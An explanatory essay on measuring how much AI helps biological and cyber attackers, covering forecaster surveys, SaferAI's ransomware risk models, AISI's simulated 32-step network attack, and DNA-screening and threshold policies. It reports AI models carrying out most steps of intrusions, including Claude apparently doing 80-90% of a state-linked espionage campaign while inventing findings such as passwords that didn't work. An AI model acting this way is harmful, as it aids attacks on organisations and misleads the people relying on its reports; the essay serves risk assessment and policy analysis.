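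Most of the panel forecast that AI would not match the best team of virologists until after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did.

If the median expert had been right about the consequences, forecasters who knew of that result should have moved from 0.3% towards 1.5%. The later survey about the Active Site laboratory trial suggests that they didn't. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the trial's results came out. The median forecast for a large outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The two surveys are not fully comparable, because the participants were not the same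 group and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, people's answers to an "if" question may be a poor guide to what they will believe once the condition comes true.

The trial's results could also be used to score the forecasts. The superforecasters predicted that 8% of beginners would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 16% with AI. The virologists, who knew the work best, predicted 30% and 40%. The actual figures were 6.6% with the internet alone and 5.2% with AI. With so few people in each group, the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The earlier panel had underestimated AI on a written test, while this one overestimated its help in a laboratory, so always adjusting such forecasts in the same direction would not correct them.

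After seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts, 65 of the participants answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also found that participants agreed more closely on how various results from future trials would change the risk. They think the new information created more consensus. That may be right, but people who see one another's forecasts can also converge on a wrong estimate.

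The participants also considered a future trial in which 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median forecast only about doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%, even though AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. In Righetti's model, the annual risk would also roughly double if both of the less expert groups became five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and nothing else changed, because most of the baseline risk comes from trained biologists, whom the improvement wouldn't affect.

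## Estimating how much AI helps with cyber intrusions

In a cyber intrusion, someone breaks into computers, for example to steal data or demand money. Each attempt takes little effort, so a criminal group can try hundreds of companies a year. The targets are different companies, unlike the burglar's ten tries at the same door, so a tool that doubles the group's chance of success at each one doubles the number of victims.

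Cyberattacks also leave far more records than biological attacks. Police forces, insurers and security companies count incidents, ransoms and losses every year, although victims hide some of them. An intrusion takes place on computers, so an AI system can do the work itself, whereas a person still has to carry out the laboratory work that a chatbot advises on. An analyst therefore has to measure what AI can do alone as well as how much it helps a person.

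### How the risk models work

In December 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. The attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies, and the attacks include email fraud, espionage, sabotage of infrastructure, and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The researchers left out attacks where they expected AI to add almost nothing, so their results don't measure how often AI matters across all cybercrime.

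Every model multiplies four risk factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage each success does. For ransomware attacks on small companies by organised groups of about ten people, the baseline without AI is:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

This means about 128 successful attacks a year. The 0.064 is the product of the chances of passing each step, given that the attacker has passed the one before. The damage is about $165,000 in ransom, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't, plus $650,000 in recovery costs.

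The researchers took these figures mostly from the previous two or three years, before attackers used AI widely. They still had to guess at some values because the sources disagreed. One source put the average ransom payment at about $550,000 and another at $3.9 million, and figures for the share of victims who pay ranged from 30% to more than half. The chance of success is especially hard to find because attackers rarely publicise their failures.

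The researchers could check their total, which isn't possible with GovAI's model of epidemics. If all ransomware crews earned as much per person as these ten groups, they would collect about $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that one company recorded worldwide for 2024. But a model with twice as many attempts and half the chance of success would have passed the same check.

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how likely attackers would be to pass a particular step if they had an AI model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. When a new model comes out, an analyst can use its scores to find the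 matching estimates without asking the experts again.

The benchmarks test only some of the skills that attackers need. Neither measures how well a model deceives people, though that is central to email fraud. The researchers also doubt that either benchmark is closely related to the size of a ransom.

Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part, and they gave estimates only for the small-company ransomware model. Each had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, then discuss the answers and revise them. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the team's own account, the process cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. One expert estimated a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

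For the other eight models, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five different experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that simulated experts like these are cheap and fast enough to keep estimates current as threats change. For the ransomware model, which both people and Claude estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the people's on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the people's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. Claude also sometimes predicted that an AI model that could solve harder tasks would help less, which makes no sense when that model can also solve all the easier ones.

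The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation of the yearly damage.

### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

The researchers measure efficacy uplift as the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, and volume uplift as the same ratio for the total number of attempts. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 2% to 3%, the number of attackers from 10 to 12 and each attacker's yearly attempts from 200 to 250. Efficacy uplift is then 1.5, and volume uplift is (12 × 250) / (10 × 200), also 1.5. Successful attacks rise from 40 to 90 a year, a factor of 2.25.

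Target uplift, the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims, has no simple formula, so the researchers compared pairs of models with small and large targets.

The table gives Claude's estimates for ransomware against small companies. Each cell shows the most common result of the simulation, followed by the range that contains the middle 90% of results.

| | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
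|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Damage per year | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The $103 million can't be compared directly with the baseline of $102 million, because the baseline multiplies best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is higher. When the researchers simulated the baseline in the same way, the risk was higher with the AI of late 2025. The two columns of the table are comparable, and between them the chance of success grows by a factor of 2.7, the number of groups by about 1.5 and the attempts per group by about 1.2.

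The AI of late 2025 increased the average estimated damage in seven of the nine models. The largest increase was in email fraud by amateurs, because AI can write personalized messages and research their recipients. More skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than unskilled ones. No single factor explained most of the increase across the models, but the number of attempts per attacker never contributed the most. Attackers who try more often also need more equipment and run a greater risk of arrest.

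Estimated damage fell in the other two models, which cover espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. One reason Claude gave was that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The fall also reflects a flaw in the method, because Claude often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average even when the best guess rises. Suppose the baseline gives a 90% chance of one attack and a 10% chance of 20, for an average of 2.9. If the estimate with AI is exactly two attacks, the most likely number doubles but the average falls by almost a third. The two negative results are therefore poor evidence that AI hindered attackers.

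The evidence for target uplift was mixed. The number of groups attacking small companies rose, but the number attacking large ones hardly rose at all. AI attracted more attackers to large infrastructure sites than to small ones, but successful attacks increased less at the large sites.

The researchers call these results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The estimates for current AI describe models as of October 2025, and later models are much more capable.

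### What a chain of steps leaves out

The models hold defences constant and assume that attackers have AI without working safeguards. They also treat the four factors as independent. Fabien, a commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, criticised this, pointing out that the number of attacks could rise sharply once an attack became very profitable, and that companies losing a lot of money would improve their defences. He thought experts would take such reactions into account if researchers asked them directly for the total damage.

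The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad question may each have a different attack in mind. It cited older studies in which breaking a question into parts had improved estimates. Fabien answered that experts who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree with the model the organisers chose for combining the steps. His criticism is strong when the aim is to estimate the total. It matters less when the aim is to find which step AI helps with most, which can't be worked out from a single figure for total damage. The team would like to ask both kinds of question and compare the answers.

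SaferAI had not yet tested its estimates against real incidents. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests a test in which a model's makers would review it if it predicted a tenfold rise in damage but recorded losses didn't change. A smaller effect would be hard to detect. In one survey, the average ransom payment rose from $1.5 million to $3.9 million in a year, so nobody could pick out a 20% increase caused by AI.

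Some attacks can't be estimated from typical attempts and typical damage. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. One such program can hit many organisations at once, so an average over ordinary attacks is a poor guide to the damage it could do. An analyst who wants to know how much AI changes cybercrime as a whole also needs a baseline for total damage, which GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* tries to estimate.

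### Which phases AI makes cheaper

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for evaluating AI's cyberattack capabilities focuses on how much AI reduces the resources an attacker needs. Its researchers started from more than 12,000 real cases in which people had tried to use AI in attacks, and chose seven representative kinds of attack. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes, they divided these attacks into phases and asked experts what share of an attacker's resources each phase takes. A phase that takes at least 10% counts as a bottleneck. The researchers then measured how much AI reduces the resources needed to get through the bottlenecks.

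SaferAI instead looks for the steps at which attackers most often fail. It takes the negative logarithm of the chance of passing each step and divides it by the sum for all steps. For the burglar, this gives the following shares:

| Stage | Chance of passing | Share of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cottage | 0.5 | 15% |
| Getting in | 0.1 | 50% |
| Carrying the goods | 0.4 | 20% |
| Selling the goods | 0.5 | 15% |

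The bottleneck can differ between the two methods. Suppose the burglar needs two hours to find the cottage, half an hour to get through the door, five hours to carry the goods and two and a half to sell them. The door takes 5% of the ten hours, so it falls below DeepMind's 10% threshold, even though he fails there most often.

The time each stage takes and its chance of success can be combined to calculate the average time per success. If the burglar gives up whenever he fails at a stage, an average attempt takes 2.55 hours, because he seldom gets as far as carrying anything. He succeeds once in 100 attempts, so each success takes him 255 hours, 200 of which he spends looking for cottages. Halving the search time would cut the total to 155 hours, and doubling his chance of success at the door would cut it to about 143. An analyst would have to consider both time and chances of success to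 notice both improvements.

Cost matters particularly to criminals who want a profit. Suppose an attack costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of earning $50,000. It brings in $500 on average, so it isn't worth doing. If AI cuts the cost to $400, the attack becomes profitable and many more people may try it, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Fabien had this kind of jump in mind. Likelihood is a useful measure for more kinds of harm, including attacks by people who don't care what they spend.

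In SaferAI's ransomware model, the bottleneck changed as AI improved. Attackers without AI had more trouble gaining control of a computer they had entered than spreading to other computers. With the AI of late 2025, spreading became the harder step. A company that planned its defences around the old bottleneck might need to revise them.

### A simulated attack on a company's network

Researchers can run trials of cyberattacks because people can practise them on computers built for the purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned one such trial from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to AI models from 2025 and the other half none. Almost nobody finished the two harder of the three simulated attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised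 the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of people with technical training who finished by five points.

Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that novices gain more. Richard Moulange expects the opposite in biology. AI helped novices most with the first questions, and Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them the basic skills or motivation to carry on. Novices who finished did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. But this compares only people who finished, and AI may have changed which people did. Half of those with AI also had requests refused, which slowed them down.

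AISI has also tested what models can do on their own. On individual expert-level exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. To test whether models can combine such skills, AISI built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

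Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. An attacker who wants control of the network has failed if they stop halfway, though one who wants data may already have found some. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten runs. A newer version finished in six of ten.

Over 32 steps, a small gain in reliability can let a model finish many more runs. If every step were equally hard, a model that passed each one 96.3% of the time would finish three runs in ten, and one that passed each 98.4% of the time would finish six. On the same assumption, a model that averaged 16 steps should finish about one run in five. No model before Mythos Preview had finished any, which suggests that a few of the steps are much harder than the rest. Ten runs are too few to estimate completion rates precisely. The 95% confidence intervals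 are about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and 26% to 88% for six, so chance alone could explain the newer version's lead.

The simulated network has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, an attacker would get through all 32 steps only about 19% of the time, and the success rate would fall from six in ten to roughly one in ten. But an attacker who fails at one company can use the model to try another.

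The simulation also has no control group, so a completion rate doesn't measure uplift. A 60% chance of success would be almost entirely uplift for a beginner who could never have finished without AI, while an expert who would have finished in 20 hours anyway would mainly save time.

Safeguards partly determine who can use such a model, and they are easier to remove from models that people can download. AISI later found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's longer simulations as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. No model had completed the 32 steps when Opus 4.5 came out, so the comparison doesn't show that an open model could complete them by June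 2026.

### The share of the work and the uplift

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

The 80% to 90% figure is the share of the work the AI did. Uplift depends on what would have happened without the AI, so it can't be read from that share. If the burglar drives to the cottage, he makes nearly all of the trip by car, but he could have taken the bus. Similarly, a skilled team might have carried out the same espionage by hand, more slowly.

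Suppose AI did 90% of the work in attacks on 30 organisations, and three of the attacks succeeded. How much AI added depends on what the same team could have done without it. If the team would have broken into the same three organisations by working ten times as many hours, AI only saved labour. If the team had no more hours to spare, it could have attacked only three organisations without AI and would have expected 0.3 successes, so AI multiplied the number of victims by ten. If nobody on the team knew how to break in, all three successes depended on AI.

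AI can also provide a large uplift while doing a small share of the work. If a team can do every step of an intrusion except one, and AI does that step, the intrusion may succeed only because of AI, even if AI did just 5% of the work.

To convert the share of work into uplift, one would need to know:

1. what the percentage counts, since a share of actions, of hours and of difficult decisions could all be different;
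2. how skilled the attackers were, and whether they could have done the AI's part themselves;
3. how many people and hours they would have needed without it;
4. how much of the AI's part ordinary automated tools could have done;
5. how long people spent checking and correcting the AI's work;
6. how many organisations they would have attacked without it, and how many of those attacks would have succeeded.

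Time spent checking the AI's work could greatly reduce the gain. If AI takes over 90 of 100 hours of work but people spend 20 hours checking it, they still work 30 hours, so the team is about 3.3 times as productive. Without the checking, it would be ten times as productive. Anthropic reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

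Outside researchers were sceptical of the claim. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why Claude would do what attackers wanted 90% of the time when other users get refusals, flattery and invented answers. Others objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let defenders check its account or look for the same attackers. Critics also noted that the group had relied on widely available hacking tools and had succeeded only a few times.

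These objections give reason to doubt the 80% to 90% figure, which nobody outside Anthropic could verify. That much automation seems less surprising now that a model has completed a 32-step attack alone, though no one was defending against it. Anthropic's records could show what Claude did and how often people corrected it, but not how many organisations the same group would have broken into without Claude.

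## Using the estimate to set policy

An official can compare the estimated harm a technology adds with the cost of a safeguard. In GovAI's epidemic model, more capable AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. GovAI values these deaths at about $100 billion, or a little over $8 million each. A safeguard that removed a tenth of the added harm would save about 1,200 lives a year, so it would be worth about $10 billion a year.

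The official also has to estimate the share of harm a safeguard removes. A filter on an AI model can remove only the harm that AI adds, whereas a check on supplies that every attacker needs would also stop people who don't use AI. If that check removed a tenth of the 14,000 expected deaths in the AI scenario, it would prevent 1,400 deaths, worth about $11.7 billion. Two safeguards that each remove a tenth of the harm together remove 19%, not 20%, if they work independently, and less if they mostly stop the same people.

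The estimate of a safeguard's harm should include everything legitimate users lose because of it. If it delays by six months a medicine that would save 2,400 people a year, 1,200 people die who would have been saved, which offsets a full year of the safeguard's benefit.

### When an error would change the choice

The $10 billion estimate could easily be five times too high or too low. The table shows what an official should do about four imaginary safeguards if the true benefit is a fifth of the estimate, equal to it, or five times as high.

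| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Benefit is $2 billion | Benefit is $10 billion | Benefit is $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| $5 billion | Reject | Adopt | Adopt |
| $30 billion | Reject | Reject | Adopt |
| $80 billion | Reject | Reject | Reject |

A fivefold error in a safeguard's estimated benefit changes whether it is worth adopting only if the safeguard costs between a fifth and five times the estimate. People who disagree about the size of a risk can therefore still agree to adopt the cheapest safeguards and reject the most expensive ones.

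The experts and forecasters who reviewed GovAI's model disagreed with it by less than that. Their median estimates of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year, half the increase in the model, so a tenth of it would be worth about $5 billion. But the model's range is far wider than a factor of five, running from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year in the AI scenario. Under the model's assumptions, $10 billion is also a low figure, because the model's central figures are medians rather than averages.

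When a plausible error would change the choice, better evidence can be worth a lot. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 billion a year, and its benefit is equally likely to be $10 billion or $2 billion. The average benefit is $6 billion, so adopting the safeguard gains an average of $1 billion a year. An official who could first learn the true figure would adopt the safeguard only if the benefit was $10 billion. That would gain $5 billion half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $2.5 billion, so the information is worth $1.5 billion a year. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. No single trial could settle such a question, but one that even slightly improved the official's chance of choosing correctly would be worth many times its cost.

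### Choosing the stage to protect

A safeguard, like a tool, has the largest effect at the bottleneck. Lowering the burglar's chance of getting through the door by five percentage points, from 0.1 to 0.05, halves the number of successful burglaries. The same reduction in his chance of finding the cottage, from 0.5 to 0.45, prevents only one in ten. A better lock also inconveniences only the owner, while removing cottages from the map would inconvenience every visitor.

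Governments can make things worse if they misjudge which stage matters. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supported this at first, but told Hear This Idea that her interviews later changed her mind about some of the institutes. The policy worked well where the important knowledge belonged to individuals, but where it belonged to teams, the money kept the teams together and so preserved the knowledge that a new weapons programme would have needed most.

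### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Buying synthetic DNA is the usual example of a stage that suits a safeguard. Many biological projects need synthetic DNA, and most laboratories buy it from specialised companies. A supplier that screens orders compares each one with known dangerous sequences. If an order matches, the supplier looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill it. Screening is an obstacle to an attacker whether or not a chatbot helped with the planning.

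American suppliers began screening voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made a virus from synthetic DNA, and describes later rules as reactions to events. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). Scientists with federal life-science grants would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. In May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the replacement took until 5 November 2026.

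The new policy is stricter. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out its main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
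- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against their whole institution.

The rules take effect in phases, and in full in October 2027. The benchtop machines matter because a laboratory that prints its own DNA places no order for a supplier to check. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* warned about this gap before the new policy came out.

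However, the policy reaches buyers through their funding, and a dangerous buyer may have none. The attackers in GovAI's model are individuals and very small groups, and the policy doesn't require anyone to screen orders from private customers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, says Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that suppliers will respond by screening all their customers, which would hinder skilled people acting alone. NTI points out that nothing requires this, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for it.

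Two bills in Congress would close the gap, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, but neither had become law by mid-November 2026. The Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). California's legislature has considered a similar bill.

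DNA suppliers have asked for a law requiring screening. Jason Gammack, an executive at one of them, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a competitor that skips it may win the sale. He has a commercial interest in imposing the same costs on his rivals, but his account of the incentives is convincing. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed an open letter for mandatory screening. FAI, one of the letter's organisers, presents it as a sign of broad support in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest too, because strong screening of DNA orders would reduce the harm their models could do, and other companies would pay for it.

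The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to a January briefing by ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers.

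### Going round a safeguard

A safeguard at one stage loses value if people can avoid it. Suppose a town has ten locksmiths, and eight of them check that customers own the house they want opened. Each of the eight catches nine burglars in ten. A burglar who picks a locksmith at random is refused 72% of the time, but one who knows which two never check can avoid refusal by going to one of them.

Persistence helps him almost as much. If he picks at random up to five times, the chance that somebody agrees rises from 28% to about 81%. But if every refusal leads to his arrest, his chance stays at 28%. Reporting can therefore matter more than a small improvement in the checks.

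In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set 2030 targets for DNA suppliers that address these problems. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. They also want policies that stop malicious buyers from easily finding out which suppliers are lax, while keeping access cheap and easy for legitimate customers.

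Some ways of avoiding the American policy don't involve orders. In 王方's report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only in the United States, that it doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists have other ways to alter DNA. She still supports screening as one measure among many. Screening software also goes out of date. A study published in October 2025 found that some AI-altered designs could get past it in computer tests. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, companies had already distributed fixes when the study appeared, but someone has to keep paying for them. NIST's duties under the new policy depend on funding it may not receive.

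A safeguard that people can avoid may still be useful if avoiding it is slow, expensive or risky. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls work this way. A secret programme that can't buy what it wants from one supplier has to combine equipment from several, and the parts may not fit together. Its scientists then need more experiments and expertise, which delays the project and may stop it. She makes a similar argument for inspections, which have led secret programmes to halt work, move equipment and destroy documents even when the inspectors found nothing.

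An analyst should therefore estimate a safeguard's effect after attackers have responded to it. For example, a safeguard might remove 50% of the added harm if no attackers avoided it. If 80% of them find another way that works equally well, the safeguard removes only 10%. If the other way works half as well for them, the safeguard removes 30%.

### How current rules define enough help

AI companies and lawmakers mostly set thresholds instead of using such calculations. They describe a level of help that is too much, and require stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. The thresholds differ in who is being helped, what the help is compared with, and which outcome they cover, so the same model can reach one threshold but not another.

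The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" level for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, defined as people with a basic technical background in a relevant field, that enables them to create known threats. This assistance is measured against the tools available in 2021. A higher level, "Critical", covers models that could help experts create highly dangerous new threats, or could carry out the whole process of creating a threat without people.

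Anthropic also separates known from new weapons. Its CB-1 level covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training. CB-2 covers help for more capable groups with new weapons that could do far more damage than past ones. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closest to the calculation at the start of this discussion. Its biological threshold depends on whether helping people with low to moderate resources would add severe expected harm.

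California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use. The law covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon of mass destruction. It excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

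The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the code, companies should consider whether a model risks "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve, at any stage from design to use.

| Rule | Actor | Baseline | Outcome |
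|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Tools of 2021 | Creating a known threat |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | The internet, in the company's trials | Making and using a known weapon |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | More capable groups | The internet, in the company's trials | Making and using a new, far more damaging weapon |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to moderate resources | Reference scenarios | Extra expected harm on a severe scale |
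| California's SB 53 | Anyone | Public information from sources other than such models | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| EU Code of Practice | Malicious actors in general | None with a fixed date | Lower barriers or greater impact |

The choice of baseline alone can decide the result. Suppose 2% of novices could complete some task with the tools of 2021, 6% can with the chatbots already on sale, and 7% can with a new model. The success rate with the new model is 3.5 times the rate with the 2021 tools, but less than 1.2 times the rate with its rivals. OpenAI's fixed baseline year prevents a series of small increases from going unnoticed. California's baseline also leaves out rival models, but it moves as the internet changes. And it concerns information, while a model's most useful help may be diagnosing what went wrong in a particular experiment. A company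 could repeat the old claim that chatbots add nothing by arguing that all the information its model provided was already public. Courts would then have to decide how similar the public version was.

None of these rules gives a number for "meaningful", "significantly" or "expert-level". In the example above, one company could call an increase from 2% to 7% meaningful because the success rate more than tripled, and another could dismiss it because 93% of novices still fail.

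The outcomes are also hard to compare. GovAI concludes that its AI scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which it puts at $100 billion, and would move the danger into a more serious category in a risk register such as the UK's. But GovAI's $100 billion is an expected yearly loss, averaged over a period that includes many years without an epidemic. A single epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would cost about $21 trillion at the same value per death, and would exceed the $100 billion threshold however unlikely it was. The definition specifies how large the harm has to be, but not how probable.

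### Lines and degrees

A threshold can bring back the all-or-nothing judgement that a careful estimate was meant to replace. A company measures how much its model helps and announces whether the model has crossed the threshold. Readers then assume that a model below the threshold is safe and that one above it lets anyone make a weapon.

Chance can also determine whether a model meets a policy threshold. Suppose a company will add safeguards if its model raises novices' success rate by at least ten percentage points, and it tests this by comparing 100 novices who have the model with 100 who don't. Without the model, 10% succeed. A model with a true gain of nine points would meet the threshold in about 46% of such trials, and a model with a gain of 11 points would meet it in about 62%. The company might therefore put strict safeguards on one model and none on the other, even though the two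 are almost equally dangerous.

Defenders of thresholds reply that a promise needs a clear line. A company that has agreed only to "respond in proportion" can always decide that a model is slightly less worrying than it seemed, especially when a competitor is about to release one. If the company names a level in advance, its staff can prepare safeguards before they are needed, and outsiders can tell if it breaks its promise. Speed limits work the same way. The danger of driving rises smoothly with speed, but drivers and police need a specific number to know what is allowed.

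This is a good argument for having lines, but not for having only one. Safeguards can get stricter as risk rises, just as speeding fines usually rise with speed. The next table compares three imaginary packages of safeguards. The light one might be monitoring and basic filters, the medium one might add identity checks for sensitive uses, and the heavy one might keep the model from the public. Each cell in the last three columns shows the yearly benefit minus the cost.

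| Package | Yearly cost | Share of added harm removed | If added harm is $100 billion | If it is $20 billion | If it is $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $0.2 billion | 10% | $9.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Medium | $2 billion | 30% | $28 billion | $4 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| Heavy | $15 billion | 50% | $35 billion | −$5 billion | −$12.5 billion |

The best package is heavy at $100 billion, medium at $20 billion and light at $5 billion. A government that considered only the heavy package would do nothing in the last two cases, and would give up $4 billion a year in one of them. Similarly, GovAI thinks its scenarios of help in the laboratory and with planning would probably require some targeted safeguards, and that its more damaging scenarios would require more.

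With several thresholds, chance can still put a model on the wrong side of one, but the mistake is less serious. A model that falls just short of the threshold for the medium package still gets the light one.

### "Cannot rule out" as a standard

Anthropic tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would provide meaningful help. This standard puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, rather than having a company tighten safeguards only after showing that its model is dangerous.

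Whether a company must show danger or rule it out matters most when the evidence is weak. If none of ten novices completes a task with AI, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. If none of 100 does, the upper limit is about 3%. A company that has to show danger can avoid safeguards by running a trial too small to detect it. Requiring the company to rule danger out gives it a reason to pay for good evidence, because it needs a large trial before it can relax its safeguards. This is a serious advantage in a field where small trials are common.

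But no trial can rule out every degree of help. If the company doesn't say how much help it wants to rule out, or with what confidence, the standard will eventually apply to every useful model and no longer separate dangerous models from others. People may also misread the phrase. Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, accurately report Anthropic's announcement that it couldn't conclusively exclude the possibility. A headline writer can easily turn that into a finding that the model enables biological weapons.

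A more useful version would be "we cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, that the model raises the success of science graduates at this task by ten percentage points or more". An official could use that figure to calculate expected harm, but should include the whole range of plausible values, because treating the worst value as true would make almost any safeguard look worthwhile.

### Safeguards when rivals release similar models

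OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The argument for such a clause is that a safeguard achieves less when attackers can use another model. Suppose a company's safeguards prevent $10 billion of harm a year when no rival model is available. If half of the attackers they stop would switch to a rival and do as much harm with it, the safeguards prevent only $5 billion. Even if 98% switched, the safeguards would still prevent $0.2 billion of harm, so the company should keep them if they cost $0.1 billion. The rival's release alone therefore doesn't justify dropping the safeguards. The company would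 have to show how much of their benefit had disappeared.

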